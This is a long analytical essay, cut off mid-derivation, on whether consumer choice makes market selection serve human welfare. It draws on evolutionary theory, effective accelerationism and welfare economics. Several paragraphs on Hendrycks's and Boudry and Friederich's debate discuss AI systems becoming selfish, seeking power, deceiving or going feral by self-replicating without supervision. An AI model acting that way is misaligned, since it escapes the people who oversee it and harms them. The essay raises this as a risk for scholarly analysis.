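# Does consumer choice make markets serve human welfare?

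## What nature selects for and what markets select for

Market selection is the process by which profitable products and firms grow while unprofitable ones shrink or close. Economists have long compared it to natural selection, which spreads traits that help creatures reproduce, whether or not those creatures live well. Markets might similarly spread whatever earns money, whether or not it improves people's lives. The usual reply rests on consumer sovereignty, the doctrine that buyers' choices direct production and that buyers are the best judges of their own good. On this view, market selection differs from natural selection because buyers do the selecting, and unlike drought and disease, they have aims and some foresight.

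### Three conditions for selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). A population evolves as long as all three hold.

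These principles apply to culture as well as genes, because they do not specify how traits pass from parent to offspring. They also do not specify why one variant does better than another. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in a broth with more food than they need. Neither deprives the other of anything, but the strain that divides faster makes up a growing share of the whole. The principles apply even to molecules that are not alive. In experiments that Lewontin describes, Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it, and copying errors produced variants. In the presence of a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant variant took 2.0.

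As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?*, products also meet the minimal conditions. Many different products compete for customers. Most new ones descend from earlier ones, as today's bicycles descend from Victorian machines that were harder to ride and broke more often. Consumers buy some goods and ignore others, which causes some product lines to flourish and others to go extinct. Boudry and Friederich do not regard this as a textbook case of Darwinian evolution, because firms copy features from rivals as well as from their own earlier models, which mixes lines of descent, and engineers sometimes redesign a product from scratch, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes.

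Nature and markets differ in what they select for. Nature selects for number of offspring, and a creature's welfare affects selection only so far as it changes that number. Lewontin's review includes cases where selection favours something that harms the creature. In a tumour, natural selection among the body's cells favours the fastest-dividing ones, which crowd out the normal cells. House mice carry gene variants that get into more than their share of sperm, although mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile.

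Markets select for profit. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, whom Sandra Peart and David Levy quote in an essay for Econlib, called reproductive success the analogue of profit. A product line lasts as long as someone can cover the cost of making it, and it spreads when its earnings pay for new factories or attract imitators. Buyers' preferences are the main influence on profit, but they are not what markets select for. A firm whose customers love its product will still close if they won't pay what it costs to make, and a firm can prosper by selling things its customers later regret buying.

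### The quarrel over the techno-capital machine

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is an enthusiastic modern version of the comparison between natural selection and markets. The movement announced itself on Twitter in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Two months later, the pseudonymous writers Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work), and that this tendency produced life, then intelligence, and finally firms and states. Firms and states compete for resources, and the writers argue that capitalism typically moves resources to the competitors that are useful to civilisation as a whole.

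Their case against regulation borrows a result from genetics, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. As they state it, average fitness in a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They infer that a regulator who narrows the range of experiments slows adaptation. They also think no regulator knows enough about such a chaotic system to steer it well. They recommend "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" instead, and they call the end point of that process the technocapital singularity.

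The theorem supports less than this. In its barest form, suppose that each product line *i* holds a share *pᵢ* of the market and grows at a fixed rate *fᵢ*, and that average growth is *f̄*. Each share then changes at the rate *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*), and average growth rises at the rate

Σ *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)²,

which is the variance of the growth rates. So far Jezos and bayeslord are right. But take any other fixed trait *zᵢ*, such as the good that a product does. Its average changes at the rate

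Σ *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)*zᵢ*,

which is the covariance between the trait and growth. Variety speeds up adaptation to whatever makes products grow. It makes people better off only if the products that grow faster are also the ones that do more good, and if they do less good, the same variety speeds up the decline.

Jezos and bayeslord do not promise that humans will benefit. They want a larger and more intelligent civilisation that captures more energy, and they profess no particular allegiance to biological life. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen does promise benefits to humans in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which Fortune (2023) described as an effective-accelerationist manifesto. He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase from the earlier accelerationist writer Nick Land, and holds that it "makes natural selection work for us". He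 argues that because buyers and sellers are free to refuse, an exchange happens only if both sides gain. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that creators of technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, and concludes that the other 98% goes to society. This split does not show whether buyers judged the value correctly, or how much the technology harmed people who neither made it nor bought it.

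Critics deny that whatever survives selection must be beneficial. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Biological evolution as an analogy for the market economy*, treats both processes as powerful and amoral, noting that evolution produced parasites and cancers as well as people, and that markets bring depressions as well as growth. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* accuses effective accelerationism of putting a technological imperative above human dignity. Darwin himself distinguished selection from happiness. In a passage that Peart and Levy quote, he proposed to judge the social instincts of animals by the "general good", meaning the greatest number of individuals reared in full vigour and health, rather than by general happiness.

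The defenders answer that all this describes selection in which no one does the choosing. For Peart and Levy, this is the boundary between classical economics and Darwinism, because Adam Smith and Thomas Malthus wrote about people who foresee the consequences of their actions, while Darwin adapted Malthus to creatures that do not. Boudry and Friederich make a related point against the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects competition to breed selfish AI systems. They argue that Lewontin's conditions also hold when an intelligent agent does the choosing, and that the results can then be very different. Dog breeders, for example, wanted meek and obedient animals and got them through domestication.

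Foresight alone does not ensure that markets serve human welfare. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs got them too, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a firm may beat its rivals by satisfying consumers or by "just manipulating" them. Selectors with aims push products towards those aims, so whether people end up better off depends on how closely what buyers want at the moment of purchase matches what is good for them.

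### Welfare, preferences and surplus

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three groups, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that it includes goods such as knowledge or friendship, which benefit a person apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. Economists settled on the satisfaction of desires or preferences, largely because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed and money provides a scale.

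A preference is satisfied when what the person prefers comes about, even if the person feels no satisfaction, as Fumagalli (2025) points out in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. The philosopher Derek Parfit used an example to show that satisfying preferences can fail to improve welfare. A free and plentiful drug gives its users a very strong desire for another dose every morning. Taking it brings no pleasure, but going without it brings severe suffering. Someone who starts taking the drug will satisfy a strong desire every day for life, yet there seems to be no reason to start.

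Ordinary mistakes cause the same trouble, since people who are wrong about a product may prefer what is worse for them. Fumagalli would count only informed preferences, which are those people can form with accurate information and considered judgement. This standard is stricter than counting the preferences people happen to have, but less strict than counting the "ideal" preferences of someone with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the idea that welfare is preference satisfaction. They treat preferences as evidence of welfare, which is reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that this does not fully solve the problem.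 Both remedies lead to much the same conclusion about markets, that a purchase is a good sign that buyers are better off when they understand the product and buy it for their own benefit. Whether they do is a factual question, and the answer varies by product.

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its buyer minus the price. Someone who pays 7 for a thing worth 10 to them has a surplus of 3. The definition is ambiguous because "worth" can mean what the buyer expects the product to be worth or what it turns out to be worth, and these can differ.

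### The accounts of a single sale

Five quantities are enough to describe a sale. Let *v* be the true value of the product to its buyer, in money, and *s* its perceived value, which is what the buyer expects it to be worth when choosing. Let *p* be the price, *c* the cost of production, and *x* the external cost, meaning harm that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. The buyer really gains *v* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *c*. Add the two gains, subtract the harm, and the price drops out:

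(*v* − *p*) + (*p* − *c*) − *x* = *v* − *c* − *x*.

The price only moves money from buyer to seller. A sale adds to welfare if the product's value to the buyer is greater than the cost of making it plus the harm it does to others.

Nobody in the shop acts on that sum. The buyer compares *s* with *p* and picks the product with the largest difference, and the seller stays in business on *p* − *c*. Suppose that two products, A and B, are on the same shelf:

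| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of production (*c*) | 6 | 6 |
| Price (*p*) | 7 | 7 |
| Perceived value (*s*) | 10 | 12 |
| True value (*v*) | 10 | 7 |
| Harm to others (*x*) | 0 | 2 |
| Surplus the buyer expects (*s* − *p*) | 3 | 5 |
| Surplus the buyer gets (*v* − *p*) | 3 | 0 |
| Seller's profit (*p* − *c*) | 1 | 1 |
| Added to welfare (*v* − *c* − *x*) | 4 | −1 |

Buyers pick B, which seems to offer a gain of 5 where A offers 3. But B is worth exactly the 7 they paid, so they gain nothing and miss the 3 that A would have given them. They are no worse off than before they bought B, and they may never find out what they missed. Each sale of B reduces welfare by 1, whereas a sale of A would have added 4.

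A little rearrangement shows where the buyer's ranking and the welfare ranking part company:

*s* − *p* = (*v* − *c* − *x*) + (*s* − *v*) + *x* − (*p* − *c*).

Buyers choose the product that seems the best bargain. The size of the apparent bargain equals the product's contribution to welfare, plus the buyer's overestimate of its value, plus the harm to others that the buyer ignores, minus the seller's margin. If buyers judge correctly, nobody else is harmed and margins are equal across products, ranking products by apparent bargain gives the same order as ranking them by contribution to welfare. Buyers who think only of themselves will then choose the product that does the most good, as defenders of consumer choice claim.

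Most of the damage in the example comes from the buyers' mistake. If they saw that B is worth only 7, they would expect no gain from it and choose A, which would also end the harm to others. Removing the harm but not the mistake would achieve less, because buyers would still choose B, which would then add 1 per sale instead of 4. Charging the maker of B for the harm would not be enough either. With a charge of 2, the maker could raise the price to 8 and break even, and B would still seem to offer a gain of 4, compared with 3 from A.

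The maker of A then loses customers, and other firms copy the feature that made B succeed, its appearance of being worth 12. This copying plays the role of heredity. When the two products sell equally, the average sale adds 1.5 to welfare. Once B has replaced A, each sale subtracts 1. The covariance in the earlier formula is negative here because the product that does less good gains sales.

These numbers are invented, and others would make the better product win. In real markets, the outcome depends on the sizes of the terms. Perceived value may match true value closely for bread, which people buy every week, but poorly for a pension, which they may choose only once. The outcome also depends heavily on whether buyers can switch, because a lone seller of B could charge almost 12 for something worth 7. The people who bear *x* are not the buyers, so they cannot respond by withholding a purchase.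 In the LessWrong essay's example, a factory discharges its waste into a lake from which others drink.

Money is an imperfect measure of welfare because adding up gains in money treats a dollar as equally important to everyone. A person with very little money cannot bid much even for something that would change their life, so it matters how money is distributed.

The defence of market selection also assumes that the buyer is a human who is affected by the purchase. A program that shops for someone is not affected by what it buys, and when machines buy things to build or run other machines, it may be hard to identify the person whose life gives *v* its value.

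## The case that buyers make markets serve people

The case for consumer choice rests on two claims. The first is that buyers control which products survive. The second is that the surviving products are good for buyers, because buyers choose for their own good. The doctrine's best-known defenders spent most of their effort on the first claim.

### The customer as captain

In 1905 the American economist Frank Fetter described the market as a democracy in which every penny gives a right to vote. The phrase "consumers' sovereignty" came from another economist, William Harold Hutt. Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty* reports that Hutt used it in a privately circulated manuscript in 1931 and defined it in a 1936 book. In the book, Hutt wrote that consumers are sovereign as long as they have not handed over to political institutions the power they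 exercise by demanding goods or refusing to demand them. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 2911* (2019) quotes his view that economists can measure an economy's achievements only by how far they are "a response to consumers' will".

As Desmarais-Tremblay reads him, Hutt adapted John Stuart Mill's idea of the individual's sovereignty over himself, and defended consumer sovereignty as an ideal that protects liberty and tolerance. His argument did not depend on buyers choosing well, so someone could accept all of it and still think that people buy a good deal that is bad for them. He accepted that other people mould our tastes, and he doubted that "persuasive advertisement" was of much use to society. He also wanted a state strong enough to stop firms and trade unions from acquiring monopoly power. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, likewise finds that Hutt paid only passing attention to maximising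 consumers' welfare and cared mainly about who should hold power in a free society.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises made the strongest claim for consumers' control over production. In *Human Action* (1949) he compares entrepreneurs to helmsmen who must obey the captain, and "the captain is the consumer". A businessman who ignores the orders buyers give through market prices loses money, goes bankrupt, and loses his place to someone who serves them better. Firms that never deal with consumers must follow these orders too, because a shop can survive only if it buys from the suppliers who offer the best terms, and those suppliers must do the same, all the way back to the mine and the farm. Consumers therefore also determine wages, for the film star as well as the cleaner. Mises thought the market was a better democracy than political democracy because minorities also get what they vote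 for. Publishers print lyric poetry as well as detective stories, and bakers make bread for people on special diets.

Mises recognized that the rich have more votes in the market, but argued that in a pure market economy people become rich by serving consumers and stay rich only by continuing to serve them, so the inequality itself results from consumers' earlier votes. This argument explains a successful baker's fortune better than an inheritance or a land grant. The one exception he allowed to consumers' rule over the market was monopoly pricing.

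But Mises calls consumers "merciless bosses, full of whims and fancies". He claims that producers must obey them, not that they choose wisely, so a producer can stay in business by supplying what harms them. His follower Murray Rothbard raises a related difficulty in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, where he complains that Hutt wavers between treating consumers' sovereignty as a necessary fact and treating it as an ideal that producers can violate. If it is a necessary fact, it is no evidence that a market has served consumers well. If it is an ideal, someone has to check how closely each market meets it.

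### What buyers know and what prices carry

Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to expect buyers to choose better than anyone choosing for them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that most of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered and short-lived. An estate agent knows which house has just come free, and a shipper knows which steamer will otherwise sail half empty. No central office could collect such facts in time, and statistics leave them out. Knowledge of what people want is scattered in the same way, since they pursue "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

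Prices let people act on knowledge they do not have. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for it. Few people know or need to know which has happened. The price of tin rises, its users economise, some of them switch to substitutes, and the prices of those substitutes rise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust without anyone ordering them to. Hayek compares the price system to a system of telecommunications. He claims only that people "move in the right direction", not that the system works perfectly.

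This is a serious argument against replacing buyers' judgement with an official's. To overrule millions of purchases for the buyers' own good, a regulator needs to know what each buyer is trying to achieve, and usually has no way to find out. But prices reflect only what people will pay, which depends on how valuable they think a product is. When buyers overrate a product, prices transmit their mistake as efficiently as they transmit a shortage of tin. Prices would not reflect harm to a lake unless someone could charge for using it.

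Hayek later defended markets in *The Fatal Conceit* by arguing that selection favours them, because groups with market rules can feed more people and so grow and absorb other groups. *The Evolution of the Market*, an essay on Libertarianism.org that shares Hayek's admiration for unplanned order, counters that rules spread when they benefit the individuals who adopt them. If a few people in a village of subsistence fishers begin trading with richer neighbours and prosper, others will copy them, even if the extra fishing eventually wipes out the fish. The spread of market rules therefore does not by itself show that they are good for the people who live under them.

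Andreessen draws on Hayek for his claim that a central planner "knows nothing", but his main argument is that exchange is voluntary, so either side can refuse a bad deal. The threat of refusal also disciplines sellers, he says, because a seller whose buyers fail to show up either "learns and changes" or leaves the market. This argument doesn't require people to be perfect or even well intentioned. When competition lowers a price, everyone who buys the product in effect gets a raise.

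The freedom to refuse protects buyers, because they will not knowingly make a trade that leaves them worse off than refusing would. How well it protects them depends on what they would lose by refusing and whether they have judged the product correctly. The Australian economist Quiggin (2023) objected that willing buyers meeting willing sellers is "not at all descriptive" of how the internet and the web developed, as Andreessen, who made his name at the browser company Netscape, ought to remember. Many of the most popular online services charge their users nothing, so users do not agree on a price with anyone.

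### Guided selection

Boudry and Friederich restate the case in biological terms, in reply to Hendrycks. Hendrycks argues that natural selection acts on AI systems because they vary, companies copy and build on the successful ones, and the rest disappear. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he concludes that competition between companies will tend to produce selfish machines.

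Boudry and Friederich accept the first step but say that the second does not follow from it. Lewontin's conditions can hold whether or not anyone chooses which variants reproduce, but selfishness is the usual result only where selection is blind, meaning that no one with aims makes that choice. A wolf that puts its own survival first leaves more young than one that does not. People control the breeding of dogs and often kill a dog that attacks humans or keep it from mating, so a trait that helped in the wild becomes a handicap. Biologists usually define domestication as control over reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates.

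On this argument, products are domesticated too. Consumers' preferences are the main selection pressure in a market, and designers and regulators add their own. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 bred in the wild, and developers try to weed out systems that deceive or seek power. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects the systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to multiply. Firms may compete ruthlessly without making ruthless products, because they compete for the approval of people who don't want such products. In a popular version of the paper, Boudry writes that consumer preferences "ultimately determine which products succeed".

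Their two historical examples are airlines, which became much safer while competing hard for passengers, and nuclear power. Early critics of nuclear power expected rival operators to cut corners, but it became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated. Boudry credits that safety record mainly to public fear of radiation, and describes the resulting rules as draconian. Households rarely choose their electricity by reactor design, and people's wishes shaped the industry largely through politics.

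The comparison with breeding also fits designers better than shoppers. A breeder plans several generations ahead, whereas a shopper chooses a product with little thought for next year's model. Shoppers seem closer to what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people alter a breed merely by keeping the animals they like best. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, Darwin also remarked that man "can act only on external and visible characters". Buyers, similarly, can select for qualities they notice, such as taste, speed and price, but can do little to select against a slow poison or a hidden fee.

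Boudry and Friederich qualify their own argument, writing that competition need not erode safety provided that consumers' demand for safety, strict regulation and liability law set the selection pressures. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. An army that breeds AI systems for lethality fully controls their reproduction and gets lethal systems. Selectors can also misjudge what they are breeding. Before modern genetics, growers who crossed potatoes sometimes activated a dormant gene and got a poisonous crop. Today's AI developers understand the inner workings of their systems about as poorly as those growers understood potato genetics.

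The argument no longer applies if AI systems go feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could then produce selfish and dangerous machines. They add that very capable systems might instead direct their own evolution, which would not be blind. But the machines' own aims would guide that selection, so the argument's reason for expecting people to benefit would still be missing.

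Given these limits, we can conclude only that fierce competition need not produce harmful products, because the outcome depends on what buyers want and can detect. To conclude that markets serve people, we need a stronger argument, and economists have a theorem that looks as if it might provide one.

### What the first welfare theorem proves

Under the assumptions of the first welfare theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement of the economy could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. In a competitive equilibrium, prices equate supply and demand, every person buys the best basket of goods they can afford, and every firm chooses its most profitable plan.

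The proof is short. Suppose there were a rearrangement that made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new basket must cost more than her income at market prices, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their income. Had it cost less, they could have bought it with money to spare, spent the rest on a little more of something they like, and done better than they did. Write *mᵢ* for person *i*'s income and *bᵢ* for the cost of that person's new basket. Adding up over everyone gives

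Σ *bᵢ* > Σ *mᵢ*.

All income, however, comes from selling what people own, including their labour, and from the profits of firms. The firms are already earning as much as they can at these prices, so no other way of running them could yield goods worth more than people's total income. That means

Σ *bᵢ* ≤ Σ *mᵢ*.

They cannot both be true, so no such rearrangement exists. The proof does not require anyone to know what anyone else wants, which is why the theorem appeals to people who share Hayek's reasons for admiring prices.

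The proof needs each of these assumptions. Markets must be complete, meaning that people can trade everything they care about, including goods delivered next year and insurance against losing a job. Otherwise Ann's better basket may contain something with no price, and it makes no sense to ask whether she could have afforded it. Everyone must also be a price-taker, too small to move prices by buying or selling more. A lone seller whose product costs 6 to make may do best by charging 11. Someone who values it at 9 then goes without, although a sale at 7 would have helped them both. Finally, there must be no external costs, because the proof assumes that people are affected only by what is in their own baskets. A family beside a polluted lake might be much better off if the factory polluting it closed, whatever the family itself buys.

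The last assumption is that preferences are given. In the proof, "better off" means only that Ann ranks one basket above another. The proof holds even if her ranking comes from an advertisement or an addiction. John Kenneth Galbraith's complaint that producers create the wants they satisfy is therefore an objection to how people use the theorem, not to the theorem itself.

In the formula for a single sale, three terms separate an apparent bargain from a contribution to welfare, and these assumptions deal with two of them. Ruling out external costs removes the harm to others, and price-taking drives the seller's margin on the last unit sold to zero. But no assumption about markets removes the third term, the buyer's overestimate. Getting from efficiency to welfare requires the further premise that people rank things by what is good for them and know what they are buying. The whole welfare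 claim depends on this premise, and competition cannot guarantee it because it is about people.

Even with that premise, the theorem's conclusion is modest. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, since feeding the others would make the owner worse off. The theorem also doesn't show that a real economy reaches the equilibrium it describes, or that anyone invents the products worth having. Hayek thought that finding the optimum from known facts was "emphatically not the economic problem which society faces", since no one has all the facts. His own case is about how people adjust and discover things, and it has to be supported by evidence more than by proof.

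### Who gets the gains

Andreessen relies most on William Nordhaus's estimate of innovators' profits. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), Nordhaus estimated "Schumpeterian" profits, which are the profits firms earn from innovating beyond a normal return on investment and risk. In the American non-farm business sector between 1948 and 2001, he estimated, innovators at first captured about 7% of an innovation's social surplus. The extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired, rivals copied the idea, and better products arrived. Over the whole period, innovators kept 2.2% of the surplus. Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again found the share minuscule.

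Investors in the late 1990s seem to have expected technology firms to keep far more of the surplus they created than firms had in the past. The stock market value of computer, software and telecommunications firms rose by close to $6 trillion, which would have made sense if these firms could keep 90% of that surplus. At the historical rate, the rise should have been about $400 billion.

Consumer choice plausibly plays a part in this, because imitators can erode an innovator's profit only if customers are willing to switch to them. The gain then reaches buyers as lower prices. However, the share that innovators keep varies widely around the average. Drug makers with strong patents may keep a large fraction of the gains, while the knowledge behind weather forecasts is public and earns its discoverers nothing. The estimate is also based on productivity, or how much more firms produce with the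 same resources, so a cheaper way to make cigarettes counts as a gain just as a cheaper way to make penicillin does.

If innovators keep 2% on average, profit is also a weak guide to social value, which makes the figure hard to use in defence of market selection. Investors will choose an idea worth 5 to the world that returns 4 to its owner over an idea worth 100 that returns 2. When innovators keep so little, buyers get most of the benefit from the innovations that exist, but the market doesn't necessarily pick the most beneficial ones.

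In *Beyond GDP?* (2016), the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow examined how closely a country's income tracks how well its people live. They imagined someone about to live as a random resident of a country, facing its levels of consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality. They then calculated what share of American consumption would make life as a random American equally attractive. This measure has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person, though the two can still differ widely for individual countries. France had about two thirds of American income per person but about nine tenths of American welfare, because the French lived longer, worked less and shared consumption more equally.

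The agreement between the two measures gives defenders of markets limited support. It seems to count against the idea that growth mostly produces things that do people no good. But some of the agreement is built in because both measures include consumption, and the rest is little evidence of what caused it. Rich countries have sewers, vaccination, courts and public schools as well as competitive shops, and GDP includes government spending. Comparing whole countries cannot separate the effect of buyers' choices from the effects of these other things, or show whether the better of two products outsold the other.

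Estimates of consumer surplus from digital goods are more specific to individual products. The price of a free service doesn't show how much people value it, so in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis offered people compensation for giving one up for a while. They took the smallest sum a person would accept as the service's value to that person. Using this method in *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) calculated that counting the gains from Facebook adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that improvements in smartphones add about 0.63 percentage points.

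The newest figures come from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), who asked representative samples of American adults how much they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The summary of *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports that the average answer rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, while the number of adult users rose from 98 million to 115 million. Total consumer surplus, calculated over a year, therefore rose from $116 billion to $172 billion. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, individual valuations then fell slightly between March and July 2026, and growth came from new users. In an earlier comparison for 2024, Collis compared a surplus of $97 billion with American revenues of about $7 billion and concluded that about 93% of the gains had gone to consumers.

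These numbers are large, and most of the people who gave them had used the product, which makes them better judges than a first-time buyer. Still, they were reporting perceived value, and a user of Parfit's drug would also demand a fortune to miss a morning's dose. The value is also unevenly spread. In March 2026 the median answer was $11.40, less than a tenth of the mean, so a minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the total. And a large surplus does not show that the product succeeded in the market because of it. A free service funded by advertising grows by selling its users' attention, which it can do whether or not they are glad of the time they spent. If a service charges less than it costs to run, investors are funding part of its users' gain.

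Testing the doctrine requires comparing people who chose with people who did not. None of these studies does that, but two smaller ones do. The economist Joel Waldfogel (2005) found that, per dollar spent, people valued what they had bought for themselves about 18% more than gifts they had received. In rural Mexico, Jesse Cunha (2014) compared villages where a government programme handed out food with villages where it handed out cash, and found no evidence that people spent the cash on unhealthy products. Both results favour letting people choose, at least when the alternative is a gift from a well-meaning relative or a standard food parcel from the government, but neither study involved a seller who stood to profit from a bad choice.

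## The case that markets select for profit, not welfare

A firm needs profit to survive, and pleasing buyers is only one way to earn it. A firm can also make its product look better than it is, push costs onto other people, or weaken its rivals so that buyers have nowhere else to go. On this view, competition favors whichever method is most profitable.

Suppose a maker has two ways to get buyers to pay $1 more for its product. A real improvement costs $0.60 per unit and makes the product worth $1 more. New packaging costs $0.20 per unit and only makes the product look worth $1 more. The improvement raises both profit and welfare by $0.40. The packaging raises profit by $0.80 but lowers welfare by $0.20, because it uses materials and adds nothing of value. A firm that chooses the packaging gains twice as much money for expansion, and its rivals have good reason to copy it. Buyers can reverse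 this result only if they notice that the packaging added nothing.

### Profit as the test of survival

This argument takes its premise from Armen Alchian, an economist who admired markets. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he argued that firms survive if they make a profit, whatever they were trying to do and whether or not they understood why it worked. His example, which the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) takes up, is of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers will be by evening, although none of them planned the route. If the stations were on another road, different travellers would get through. Petrol stands for profit, and the argument doesn't guarantee that the road with petrol is the best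 one for customers.

Alchian also thought that the market tests firms relative to their competitors. Blume and Easley (2007) quote him in *Market Competition and Selection* as saying that the award in a race goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". A firm's survival therefore shows that it earned enough against its actual rivals, not that nobody could make a better product.

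Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that, whatever determines a firm's behaviour, the firm prospers if that behaviour happens to match the informed pursuit of maximum returns, and otherwise tends to lose resources. He concluded that economists could safely assume that firms maximise profit. This matters for welfare because the first welfare theorem describes an economy of profit-maximising firms. If selection removed all other firms, markets might end up in the efficient state that the theorem describes, even if they started far from it.

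### Contests that leave everyone worse off

The economist Robert Frank argues in *The Darwin Economy* (2011) that Darwin described competition better than Adam Smith did. Some traits, such as a hawk's sharp eyesight, help both the animal and its species. Others help an animal only by putting it ahead of its own kind. Bull elk fight over mates, and larger antlers win fights, so antlers grew until they made it hard to escape from wolves in dense woods. If every bull's antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win the same fights and more of them would escape wolves. But if only one bull's antlers shrank, he would rarely mate. Frank treats Smith's invisible hand, through which self-interest serves the common good, as the special case in which individual and group interests coincide.

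Frank argues that consumer choice can fail to serve welfare even when markets are competitive and buyers know what they are doing. One of his examples, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling, is the ice hockey helmet. A player without a helmet sees and hears a little better, so players who are free to choose skate bareheaded. The same players vote for a rule that makes helmets compulsory, because once everyone skates bareheaded, nobody has an advantage and everyone is in more danger. Someone looking only at a sports shop's sales figures would wrongly conclude that players do not want to wear helmets. Each player's choice is sensible, but it puts opponents at a disadvantage, and they have no say in it. The argument applies only to the extent that people value a product for putting them ahead of others, so it applies strongly to goods bought for status and hardly at all to bread.

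The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander generalised the point in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. A farmer who then switches off his filter earns $999, while the others earn $699. His farm can grow faster, and the others have to follow him or fall behind. Alexander concludes that whenever competitors can gain an edge by giving up something people value, those who give it up replace those who refuse.

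He also explains why this has not yet destroyed everything people value, and one reason he gives is consumer choice. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia may face intense competition, but if its coffee gets much worse, Americans will stop buying it, and if conditions get much worse, its workers will leave. Alexander considers this protection real but fragile. If a pesticide increases the harvest but makes coffee drinkers ill without their knowing why, the planters who use it will outcompete the others. If five people apply for every job, wages can fall. If a robot picks coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer needs its workers. In each case the plantation still competes, but its profit no longer depends on the welfare of the people concerned.

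Nick Land accepts that capital serves itself, and he does not object to this. In essays from the 1990s he described the history of capitalism as an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human resources, and he did not expect humanity to survive the process in any recognisable form. His version of the techno-capital machine fits the theory of selection better than Andreessen's, because the theory does not imply that the machine will work for people. But Land writes about capital as though it had aims of its own, and he gives little reason to think that firms could stop depending on human customers. As long as firms need those customers, people can still ruin a firm by refusing to buy from it.

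### Selection among firms with well-informed customers

Frank and Alexander describe cases in which one person's choice harms another, or in which buyers miss something. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Blume and Easley asked whether selection leads to an efficient outcome when neither problem arises. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had objected in 1957 that anyone who bases a belief in profit maximisation on selection should model the selection itself, which Blume and Easley did.

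In the model, workers own the inputs to production and capitalists each own one firm. A firm buys inputs today and sells its output tomorrow. Nobody can borrow, and capitalists cannot invest in each other's firms, so a firm can buy its next round of inputs only with revenue its owner has kept in the business. Some firms get the most they can from their money, while others follow worse rules. Everyone foresees prices correctly, buyers know what they like, and no firm can set its own price.

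Friedman's first claim holds up. If two firms' owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a lower return, that firm's share of capital shrinks towards zero. More patient owners reinvest more, so a patient owner of a mediocre firm can drive out an impatient owner of an excellent one. A firm that is the only maker of some good also survives, however badly its owner runs it, because the good's price would rise sharply as the firm shrank.

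The second claim, that selection leads to an efficient economy, fails. If the economy settles at a stable point, that point is a Pareto-efficient competitive equilibrium. But it may never settle, because when a firm grows, it makes more of its product, the price falls, and the firm that was the most profitable may become the least profitable.

Their simplest example has two firms, two goods and one unit of input per period. From one unit of input, firm 1 makes 1 unit of the first good and 0.1 of the second. Firm 2 makes 0.001 of the first good and 1 of the second. Let *R* be the share of the input that firm 1 can afford. Total output of the two goods is then

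*q₁* = *R* + 0.001(1 − *R*) and *q₂* = 0.1*R* + (1 − *R*).

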